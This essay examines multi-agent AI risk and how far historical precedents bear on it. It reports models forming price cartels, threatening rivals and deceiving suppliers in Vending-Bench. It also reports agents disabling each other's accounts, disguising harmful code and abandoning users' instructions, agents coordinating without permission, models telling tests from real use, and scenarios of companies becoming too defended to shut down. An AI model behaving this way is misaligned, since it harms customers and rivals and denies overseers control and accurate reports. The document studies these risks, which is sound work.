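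After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs still found price-fixing and threats in Opus 4.8, though less price-fixing than before. Later models colluded more. Anderson (2026) therefore overstates the change in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, by stating that the lying, cartels and threats disappeared. Anthropic's explanation plausibly accounts for part of the change between the two versions, but the versions may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't retrain them to check.

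The most recent results are better on cartels and mixed on honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented a history of lower prices to get a discount. It averaged $9,235 in the solo test, less than Opus 5's $11,182. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie, so a model can do well in this test without cheating. Opus 5.5 faced rivals that did not collude, which may have made it easier to stay out of cartels.

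All of this happened in simulations, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that such results don't prove how a model would behave in a live business. There is strong evidence that language models can form cartels without being told to, but it is still unclear how often they would do so with real customers and real penalties.

### A fight over one codebase

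In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model incompatible tasks. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for up to four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

Agents from every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its instructions. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. States in Jervis's security dilemma make a similar mistake when they take self-protection for hostility. But understanding each other correctly would not have ended the agents' conflict, because the program could end up in only one language and they needed somebody with the authority to choose it.

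Some agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their own harmful code, apologised and asked a human to decide. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

Anthropic warns that the most capable models often locked the others out before negotiating, so smarter agents don't necessarily make peace. The models could undo this because only a piece of software was at stake, but two armies might not be able to undo a first strike.

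In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave way. This resembles Clifton's lottery for a disputed territory, in which countries agree on a procedure to avoid a damaging fight. Unlike those countries, the losing agents were acting for someone else, and they abandoned their users' instructions in order to keep a bargain the users had not approved.

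### Copies, speed and groups

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people make mistakes at different times and for different reasons. In Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents starting a software project together gave their part the same name. When agents were free to build anything impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those working on similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

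Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and engineers can deal with them. If the agents always fail together, all thousand fail at once, about every hundred days on average. The average number of failures is the same, but the engineers can't cope with a thousand at once, and they might conclude from the quiet months in between that the system is safe.

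Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other's work. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous flaws will all miss the same flaw only one time in a thousand, but three copies with the same blind spots will all miss it close to one time in ten. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family.

The closest human precedent is probably a financial crisis in which banks that followed the same rules all had to sell at once. But those banks had different owners and staff, and some saw trouble coming. Agents in real use will have different instructions and histories and won't all be the same model, so Anthropic expects them to be more varied than in its tests, though still much more alike than people.

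Trading programs were already faster than people, but they mostly placed and cancelled orders. Current agents can also negotiate, make plans and write software, work that used to take long enough for somebody to notice a problem and object. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

A group can also lack the safety properties of its members. An agent that would refuse a harmful task may still do a harmless-looking part of it, and if a group divides the task, none of its members may see enough to refuse. This is partly an old problem, since most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb, but it undermines safety methods that test and monitor agents one at a time. Similarly, each agent might stop when its user tells it to, while another picks up the unfinished work.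 Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that does not. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated with each other without permission during security tests, and some of their actions affected outside organisations.

Groups can also reason worse than their members. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. Groups of people fail in the same way, because they discuss what everyone already knows and overlook facts that only one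 member has.

### Programs that read each other's code

Copying can also help agents cooperate. Unlike two robbers in separate cells, who can't read each other's minds, two programs might be able to read each other's code. Suppose each robber must submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One robber submits a program that stays silent if the other program is identical to it and confesses otherwise.

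If both robbers submit this program, both stay silent and each gets −1. If one robber switches to any other program, the other's program confesses. The robber who switched then gets −2 for confessing or −3 for staying silent, both worse than −1. Neither robber gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once and nobody punishes them afterwards. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of outcome a program equilibrium in 2004.

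The rule is fragile because it requires an exact match. If one program has an extra space, both programs confess, even though they are otherwise identical. Two developers who work separately would almost never write the same text. They could agree on a text beforehand, but they would first have to agree on what the program should do, and each might propose one that favors their own side.

Later designs respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. In one by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates straight away with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulated program cooperates straight away. Every program above it in the chain then copies that move, so both cooperate. The chain averages about 20 programs.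 Against this program, a robber who always confesses goes free 5% of the time and otherwise gets −2, an average of −1.9, so cooperating is still better.

This version allows differences in spelling and style, but it still requires an accurate copy of the other program and proof that the same program will make the real decision, since a cheat could show one program and run another. This is harder with language models, because reading a model's billions of numbers reveals little about how it will behave, and a hidden instruction can change what it does. Companies would also hesitate to show their product to rivals who could copy it.

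Having the same model on both sides does not guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. Although the agents were alike enough to cooperate reliably, their similarity led them all to settle on the same strategy and defect at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

### Experiments on whole populations

Some researchers propose studying these effects in large experiments on populations of agents. They would change one feature at a time, such as how believable the agents' commitments are or how much the agents can see of each other, and measure the effect on the group. They could compare audits, negotiation procedures and forms of government to see which prevent a few agents from gaining most of the power or vengeful agents from taking over. These experiments would be repeatable and cheaper than experiments on people,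 and they would test the same systems that people are worried about.

Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest launched with four agents. The agents have a shared goal, email, a group chat and their own computers. Anthropic has had up to 80 agents work on one game. Its older models left much of their work unmerged, and most of the newer ones avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files.

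The proposal's supporters have serious doubts about it. They worry that short, simple experiments may not predict what happens in a large and changing society, and that some of the assumptions needed to apply the results may be impossible to test. More realistic experiments would need access to the internet or to physical equipment, which becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. AI systems would probably have to do much of the work of reading and interpreting the results. The experiments may also be better at measuring known dangers than at discovering new ones.

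Cost also limits how many experiments researchers can run. Ten features that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and running each combination 20 times takes 20,480 runs. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine, and a year with a single agent costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, according to Andon Labs. At those prices, the full set would cost about $2 million with Sol or nearly $10 million with Opus, even with only one agent per run. Researchers would have to choose which combinations to try, and might miss the dangerous ones.

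These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts from such experiments, but weaker reasons not to run them, because small experiments can reveal bad behaviour well before anyone can say how common it will be. Anthropic found the fight over the codebase with only three agents, and Andon Labs found cartels in only a few games.

### Would the old remedies work on agents?

Reputation should restrain individual agents less than it restrains people. A trader who cheats may lose customers for years, but an owner can delete a distrusted agent and start another under a new name. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and "no colleague who remembers them". Reputation may be a better restraint on models and the companies that make them. If one copy of a model cheats, other copies are likely to do the same in similar circumstances, so a record of that cheating is useful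 to everyone who deals with the model. But such records go out of date quickly as new models come out. For example, Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 by six weeks.

The law can't fine or imprison an agent in any way that matters to it, so penalties have to fall on owners and developers, who may not know what their agents are doing. But agents do sometimes respond to rules. Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 turning down one cartel because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In another case it checked whether anyone might report it, decided that nothing prohibited price coordination, and went ahead. For now, cartels among language models should be easier to prove than silent price-matching by older software, because the agents often write their agreements down. That advantage may not last. Anderson warns that models may learn to hide misconduct if developers penalise it while it still brings high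 rewards.

Pauses should work very well where one owner controls all the agents, since the owner can stop every copy at once and agents don't panic as investors do. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), an Australian government report, has a separate chapter on agents under a single authority. Pauses should work much worse between rival companies or countries, where nobody can stop both sides. Restarting is also a problem. Investors have time to think and learn more during a market halt, but a restarted copy with the same instructions and information is likely to do the same thing again. Somebody has to change its instructions, the model or the situation before restarting it.

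Inspection could improve the most with AI agents. A developer can put exact copies of an agent through the same crisis as often as it likes and read much of the agent's reasoning, which nobody could do with the Kaiser in July 1914. But agents may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could easily tell its fully simulated tests from real use (*Claude Opus 4.8*). Inspectors would also have to test agents in groups, including groups with agents from other companies. A company that lends its model to a rival for such a test faces the same trade-off between transparency and security that kept inspectors out of air bases.

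## How much can a historical analogy prove?

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. Estimating how likely it is requires many cases, including those where nothing went wrong. Copying an old policy requires a close match between past and present. Most precedents in the debate over AI can show that a danger is possible, but they are much weaker as forecasts because people tend to remember the cases that ended badly.

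### Four uses of a precedent

People cite past cases for four purposes, and each requires a different kind of similarity.

| Purpose | What the old and new cases must share |
|---|---|
| Showing that something can happen | Whatever made it possible |
| Estimating how often it happens | Membership of a group of cases that somebody collected without regard to how they ended |
| Explaining how it happens | Every link in the chain of causes |
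| Supplying a policy to copy | The causes, and also the conditions that made the policy work |

Canada's cod fishery, which closed in 1992, proves that a shared resource can collapse under a single regulator. It can't show how often this happens, since many regulated fisheries have survived. It does help explain one way it happens, because a large AI industry could put its regulator under the kind of pressure that Canada's minister faced over jobs. But a catch limit is a poor model for AI policy, because it relies on inspectors being able to weigh fish, and there is no agreed unit for dangerous capability.

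Writers often show that something can happen and then argue as if they had shown that it probably will.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

AI researchers borrow from nuclear history more than from almost any other field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for governing AI. Critics often object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare, since a nuclear weapon has one purpose and AI has thousands. Hatz replies that only direct copying of a policy needs close similarity, and she describes three other uses of the analogy that work despite large differences.

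A historical analogy can supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, no state tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, because its rivals could sabotage the data centres it would need. An analogy can also widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. In the 1940s governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI chips is at least not unthinkable.

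Nuclear history also provides warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for that research.

Hatz is right about concepts and proposals, but warnings often need more similarity than she allows. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons only because uranium is scarce and easy to detect, then a difference between the technologies is enough to show that it may fail for AI. Ord's warning, by contrast, assumes that whatever made secrecy fail at Los Alamos would also make it fail at an AI company. That claim of similar causes needs evidence.

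Hatz also chose works that set out to learn from a nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the comparison without studying a case closely. This is a sensible way to collect lessons, but it favours researchers who already find the comparison useful. Her review is good evidence of how they use it, but weaker evidence that their lessons are correct.

Even her sample gives little support to direct copying. Many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to track than nuclear material, and nothing involving AI has alarmed governments as Hiroshima did. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium,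 though computing power comes closest.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She is less concerned about researchers than about officials. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

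Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one way, because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people. But a nuclear launch could kill millions within half an hour, whereas the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it. A rule requiring several people to approve a release would therefore deal with only part of the danger.

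Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than their titles suggest. Researchers who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can learn from those differences as well as from the similarities. Officials can't learn this way if they borrow only the name of a famous project.

The lesson also depends on which part of nuclear history people choose. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter, not nuclear war, because complicated disruption is likely to spread through global systems rather than strike all at once. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and that this was true of nuclear weapons too. Supporters of an international agency draw on the same history but want to start with international governance,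 so the analogy alone can't settle which should come first.

### From a count to a forecast

Counting many cases avoids the problem of choosing one, but the result depends on the counting method. Studies of arms races and war are an example.

Suppose a forecaster gives a dispute between two great powers a 10% chance of becoming a war, then learns that the two powers have been in an arms race. The likelihood ratio determines how far the forecast should move. It measures how much more common arms races were before disputes that became wars than before disputes that did not. In Wallace's data, an arms race came before 23 of the 26 wars (88%) and 5 of the 73 other disputes (7%), so the ratio is about 12.9. A 10% chance equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 12.9 to 9, or a chance of about 59%.

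The next table repeats the calculation with the other two studies.

| Study | Arms race came first, among wars | Arms race came first, among other disputes | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 26 | 5 of 73 | 12.9 | 59% |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 | 9 of 73 | 1.9 | 17% |
| Sample | 14 of 31 | 39 of 226 | 2.6 | 23% |

With Diehl's figures, news of the arms race raises the forecast by 7 percentage points. Replacing his figures with Wallace's raises it by another 42. This forecast therefore depends far more on how researchers coded past cases than on the news of the arms race. Diehl's sample of wars is also small. If he had counted one more of the 13 as following an arms race, his ratio would have been 2.5 and the forecast 22%.

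Sample's study has the most cases, so 23% is the most defensible of the three. But that figure also depends on the 10% the forecaster started with. War followed about 12% of the disputes in Sample's table, many of which happened before nuclear weapons existed. A forecaster who thinks these weapons have made great-power war much rarer might start at 2%, and the same arms race would then raise the forecast only to 5%.

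A race to build AI may not affect the risk of war as a race to build battleships did, so a forecast about AI must also allow for that difference. A forecaster who starts at 10% and thinks there is an even chance that the link between arms races and war also holds for AI should end up about halfway between 10% and 23%, at roughly 16%.

### The cases nobody collects

All three of those studies at least include disputes that ended peacefully. Collections of disasters leave those out, so even a very long collection does not necessarily show that disaster is likely.

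In 2026 the economist James Miller published a catalogue of thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong. He illustrates them with dozens of precedents, from the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to Chinese milk suppliers who added a toxic chemical to pass a protein test. One group of examples concerns armed forces that turned on those they served. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor and auctioned the throne, Egypt's slave soldiers overthrew the dynasty that had bought them, and in 2023 the Wagner mercenary company sent a column towards Moscow. Miller worries that people could hand similar power to AI systems whose loyalty they can't guarantee.

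Miller gives ten such examples, but suppose rulers through history hired a thousand forces of this kind. If 5% rebelled, he could choose his ten from 50 rebellions, and if half rebelled, from 500. His list would look the same either way. Miller also had extensive help from AI in writing the catalogue, and such help makes it easier to find more examples.

Loyal forces are easy to find too. The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506, and most of its members died defending one when Rome fell to a mutinous army in 1527. Gurkha soldiers from Nepal have fought for Britain since 1815. Even the Ottoman Janissaries, who are on Miller's list, served for more than two centuries before they killed a sultan. His examples of races to the bottom also leave out counterexamples. They include doping in sport and overfishing, but not the airlines or the Montreal Protocol.

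The catalogue shows, as intended, that fears about superintelligence follow familiar patterns, which is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses those fears as science fiction. But Miller concludes that people are taking on roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed". That is a claim about how such arrangements usually end, and to support it he would also need to count the guards who stayed loyal.

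Prevented disasters can distort the record in the opposite direction, because a successful prevention may leave no event to record. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. But little would have gone wrong whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. Comparing countries gives better evidence. Some that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary.

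Single cases have a different weakness, which is that nobody can rerun them. Ord acknowledges this about the Manhattan Project, as do other researchers about the failure of the Baruch Plan. A single case is more useful if something changed partway through, as in the talks over medium-range missiles in the 1980s. Studies of arms races could benefit similarly. Crescenzi and Diehl asked for more research that follows countries over time, which would include the quiet years as well as the disputes.

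### Nuclear near misses

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet warning centre reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be much larger and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite sensors. In October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing the torpedo, but by some accounts he wanted to and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

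Many people think luck kept these incidents from leading to war, since a different officer might have made a different choice. Anders Sandberg, who researches catastrophic risks, has instead concluded that if there were many near misses and none led to war, something must have been pushing strongly against war.

A simple calculation supports part of each view. Suppose there were 20 near misses, each with the same chance of becoming a war. If that chance was 10%, the world had only a 12% chance of getting through them all. If it was 1%, the world had an 82% chance. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now consider 1% nearly seven times as likely as 10%, which supports Sandberg. But even at 1% each, another 20 incidents would carry an 18% chance of war, so it would be unsafe to keep having them even if restraint explains why the earlier ones ended well.

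Survivorship bias weakens the evidence for restraint. If a nuclear war would have killed everybody, anyone alive to count would find no wars, however dangerous the incidents had been. The effect is probably small, because most nuclear wars would have left some people to record them.

We can learn more from how incidents ended than from how many there were. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. That procedure worked and would probably work again, but the 1962 submarine incident may have ended safely only because of who was aboard. If AI companies start collecting reports of near misses, they will need to record whether a procedure or chance prevented harm, because a growing list of harmless endings could otherwise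 make them overconfident.

### Korea, Munich or Dien Bien Phu?

Leaders who must decide quickly usually compare their situation with a few past events instead of counting cases. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American officials chose to fight in Vietnam in 1965. The officials compared Vietnam with several earlier crises. Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, suggested that they had to resist aggression early. Korea suggested that American troops could stop the communist half of a divided country from taking over the other half, but also that China would join the war if the troops came too close to its border.

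Khong found that the analogy with the Korean War had the most influence on President Johnson's decisions about Vietnam. It helps explain why he fought, and also why he increased the bombing gradually and rejected harsher plans that might have brought China into the war. The Munich analogy could have justified fighting, but it would not have justified this caution.

George Ball, a senior diplomat, preferred another precedent, the French defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He also argued that Korea was different because South Korea had a stable government, had suffered an open invasion, and had United Nations backing for its defence. Ball's colleagues pointed out differences in the French case, such as France's aim of keeping a colony, and kept using the Korean analogy.

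Sceptics think that leaders choose a policy first and then look for an analogy to sell it. Khong replied that officials made the same comparisons in private meetings, and that the lessons of Korea match the particular options they chose. This is good evidence that the analogy shaped their thinking, though private arguments can also be attempts to persuade. Ball's correct prediction proves less than it seems to, because when officials put forward several analogies, one may fit by chance. His method was better than the other officials' because he examined how the cases differed, and it would have been better even if the war had gone well.

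### Would governments act like nuclear rivals or like polluters?

People who think about AI and extinction disagree over the same choice of comparison. In 2021 the researcher Carl Shulman challenged Critch's stories about competing companies that gradually destroy the conditions for human life, arguing that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produced about 40% of the world's output, so a few governments could force a slowdown. If their AI systems were honest enough to warn them that they were about to die, he expected them to bargain as nuclear rivals did to avoid destroying each other, rather than as countries do over climate change, where each is asked to make sacrifices largely for the benefit of others.

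The next table shows why the choice matters.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back | Nine states | Nearly every country | A few companies and, for now, mainly two countries |
| When the harm comes | Within hours | Over decades | Disputed |
| Whether leaders expect to suffer it | Yes | Mostly not | Only if they believe the worst warnings |
| Reward for taking the risk | Small if the other side can strike back | Cheap energy | Profit and military advantage |

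Critch replied that the danger might never look like imminent death. Part of one country's economy could give up a little human control to become more productive, and other countries could copy it to keep up. Each step would be too small to make leaders negotiate. Critch put the chance of extinction through such a race at 10% or more this century. In his scenario, AI starts out with a few powerful actors, as with nuclear weapons, but harms people slowly, as with climate change.

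Another participant in the discussion imagined a faster failure, in which leaders see an AI system do well at other tasks and wrongly trust it to run a military crisis. If two such systems made threats that they would carry out automatically, a war could start before anybody could stop it. Shulman answered that an AI system powerful enough to receive such authority should also be able to predict the disaster and warn its owners. This is plausible for a system that is good at everything, but current models' abilities are uneven, and leaders may not know which tasks the models do badly. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, although he thought it unlikely.

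His comparison is also limited because nuclear rivals have held back from using their weapons but not from building them. By the mid-1980s the superpowers had more than 60,000. This record is fairly encouraging if the main danger from AI comes from using it in a war, but it is a reason for pessimism if simply building a sufficiently capable system is dangerous. The choice between these comparisons therefore depends on how the harm would arise and how soon leaders would recognise it, which neither precedent can settle.

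### Testing a proposed precedent

Five steps catch most of these mistakes. The proposal for a Manhattan Project to build advanced AI serves as an example.

1. **State the claim and its purpose.** The commission offered the Manhattan Project as a policy to copy, which is the most demanding use. It isn't enough that a government once built something remarkable in a hurry.
2. **Name what caused the old result, and check whether it is present.** The Manhattan Project brought money, scientists and factories to a problem that no company was trying to solve. AI companies already have all three, so a government programme might add less.
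3. **Find similar cases without looking at how they ended.** Other large state efforts include the Apollo programme, which reached the Moon, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set out in 1982 to build intelligent computers and fell well short of its aims.
4. **Look for the opposite lesson in the same history.** The Manhattan Project is also a precedent for racing against a rival who has dropped out. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates Hitler's decision against an all-out effort to June 1942.
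5. **Say how far the precedent should move the forecast, and what would reverse it.** Apollo and the Manhattan Project might make an official somewhat more confident that a state programme could succeed. Evidence that China was not attempting a similar sprint would remove much of the reason to start one.

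## Does a long history of study make these problems less neglected?

A long history of study makes these problems less neglected, but how much less depends on how much of that knowledge applies to AI. If even a tenth of the past work on arms races, cartels and financial crashes turned out to be useful, it could easily outweigh all the work done directly on AI agents. One more researcher would then add much less than the small size of the AI agent field suggests.

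These problems have been studied for a long time, but developers and governments have so far applied little of that knowledge to AI. Some of the problems already have regulators and experts who could take on the AI version, while others, such as threats between AI systems, have almost none.

### The value of one more worker

Funders and people choosing careers often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines these terms precisely. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would be expected to solve. Neglectedness is the percentage that one more worker adds to the existing effort, which is 1% in a field of 100 people but only 0.01% in a field of 10,000.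 Multiplying the three gives the good that one more worker can expect to do.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University's former Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in a field made up of many different problems, the benefit *B* usually grows with the logarithm of total effort *R*:

*B* = *k* ln *R* + constant

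Each doubling of effort then brings the same benefit, and the value of one more worker is *k*/*R*. Suppose every doubling solves 7% of a problem, which makes *k* about 10%. One more worker solves about 0.1% of the problem if 100 people already work on it, but only 0.001% if 10,000 do.

The rule is only approximate. Cotton-Barratt points out that American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially, as the rule predicts, but other causes may have contributed.

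*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same rule to argue that tractability varies less than people might expect. If doubling the effort normally solves 10% of a problem, a problem that is ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to make the same progress. The amount of existing effort can vary even more. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on fighting factory farming, a difference of more than 3,000 times. A bad estimate of *R* can therefore easily change which problem looks best.

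### Adding past effort to the count

80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people trying to solve the problem. Indirect effort can be much larger. For example, few people study the causes of ageing, but most progress against ageing probably comes from the rest of medical research. 80,000 Hours accounts for this by giving such problems a lower tractability score, since doubling a small direct effort adds little to the total.

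For multi-agent risk, it is clearer to put the older work into the formula. The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *D* be the years of work that people have spent directly on multi-agent risk from AI, *P* the years they have spent on the older problems, and *t* the share of that past work that transfers:

*R* = *D* + *tP*

The table shows what happens if *D* is 100 and *P* is 10,000.

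| Share that transfers (*t*) | Total effort (*R*) | Value of one more year of work, compared with no transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 1,100 | 1/11 |
| 50% | 5,100 | 1/51 |

Even a 1% transfer halves the value of new work, because the past effort in this example is a hundred times larger than the direct effort. A high *t* is still good for the world, since it means earlier researchers have already done much of the job. A funder who counts the older work this way shouldn't also lower the tractability score, because that would count the same work twice.

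Old knowledge can also make new work more productive. For example, economists already knew that a cartel needs a way to punish members who cut their prices, so Calvano's team knew to test its pricing programs for punishment. Researchers without that theory might have recorded the high prices without finding out what kept them up.

If old knowledge makes each new year of work *m* times as productive, the value of one more year becomes *mk*/(*D* + *tP*). In the example, *m* must be more than 2 to offset a 1% transfer and more than 11 to offset a 10% transfer. An elevenfold gain is plausible for a few projects but a lot to expect across a whole field. Past work therefore probably makes a newcomer less valuable, though by less than the table shows.

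The penalty may also be smaller in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature scientific fields but with the square root in new ones. If benefits follow the square root of effort, the value of one more worker falls as 1/√*R*, so a 10% transfer cuts it to about 30% of its original level instead of 9%. It is unclear which rule fits better here, because research on AI agents is new but research on cartels is not.

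*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection. Some projects are worth nothing until the final breakthrough. If that breakthrough takes a fixed amount of work, every hour counts equally, so past work doesn't make the next hour less valuable. A tamper-proof device for checking AI chips might be like this, because a device that nearly works would not reassure a rival. Most multi-agent problems don't look like this, since a partial solution to price-fixing or to accidents between agents would still do some good.

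The result also depends on how people define the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more promising than broad ones. Very few specialists work on "catastrophic threats between AI systems", while armies, diplomats and universities have worked on "conflict between groups" for centuries. Someone who measures importance with the broad definition and effort with the narrow one will make multi-agent risk look far more promising than it is.

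### Studied, solved and applied

People can study a problem for a long time without solving it. Researchers have written about arms races for about a century and still disagree about whether arming helps to cause war. People can also find an answer that nobody uses, as when Canadian scientists advised a much lower limit on cod fishing than the minister set.

Both kinds of gap exist in AI. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent had. By August 2026, according to Anderson, several security incidents had confirmed warnings of this kind. Makins and colleagues have also shown that monitoring agents one at a time is weak, but as far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring method still works that way.

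Solving a problem takes researchers, while putting the solution into use takes engineers, officials and sometimes a new law. A long bibliography can hide how little work has gone into the second job, so it makes sense to count the effort on each separately. Suppose economists have spent 10,000 person-years on the theory of collusion, and regulators have spent 20 on tests for software that colludes. If doubling the effort would do as much good in either job, one more person-year on the tests would do 500 times as much good as one more on the theory.

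### Critch's production web

The most detailed argument about where new researchers should go took place in 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It centred on Critch's "production web" story, in which companies automate their management and end up trading among themselves.

The story starts with a software assistant that studies a company's finances and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The most automated companies, in construction, property, materials and utilities, soon deal mainly with each other and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. One of these companies develops software that replaces engineers as well. Within a few years, most of the human staff have left with generous retirement packages.

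At first people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and cheap. The law also struggles to act, because competition policy in the story depends on whether consumers are worse off, and they seem to be better off. The companies trade in digital currencies, so auditors lack the usual records. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down. Eventually, resources that machines don't need run out, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

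In another version, governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or lose importance.

Critch concluded from this that an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries that use AI could bargain with each other and keep their agreements. Companies worth trillions of dollars want AI that does what they ask, so he expected them to pay for alignment research whoever else works on it. He was not asking alignment researchers to change jobs. He also worried that almost no one who studied catastrophic AI risk in technical terms also studied group processes.

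### Does the story need misaligned AI?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked why the shareholders in the story do so badly. If each company's AI served its owners, it would pay them their profits and warn the board that people were running out of water. Human companies also compete hard, and most of what they make ends up as things people want. The story seemed to him to depend on AI systems that don't do what their owners intend, which is the problem alignment research is meant to solve.

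Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time is almost certain to make at least one wrong decision in a million. He also described how a well-aligned system could drift. At first, the AI running a company meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even after it warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

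Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment when an AI drifts away from what its owner wants whenever the owner stops checking. Another participant suggested that the two might be imagining different kinds of check. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, a company that skips the check has mainly given in to competition. If checking takes nearly as much work as building the system did, the main problem is that nobody knows how to align it without that much work.

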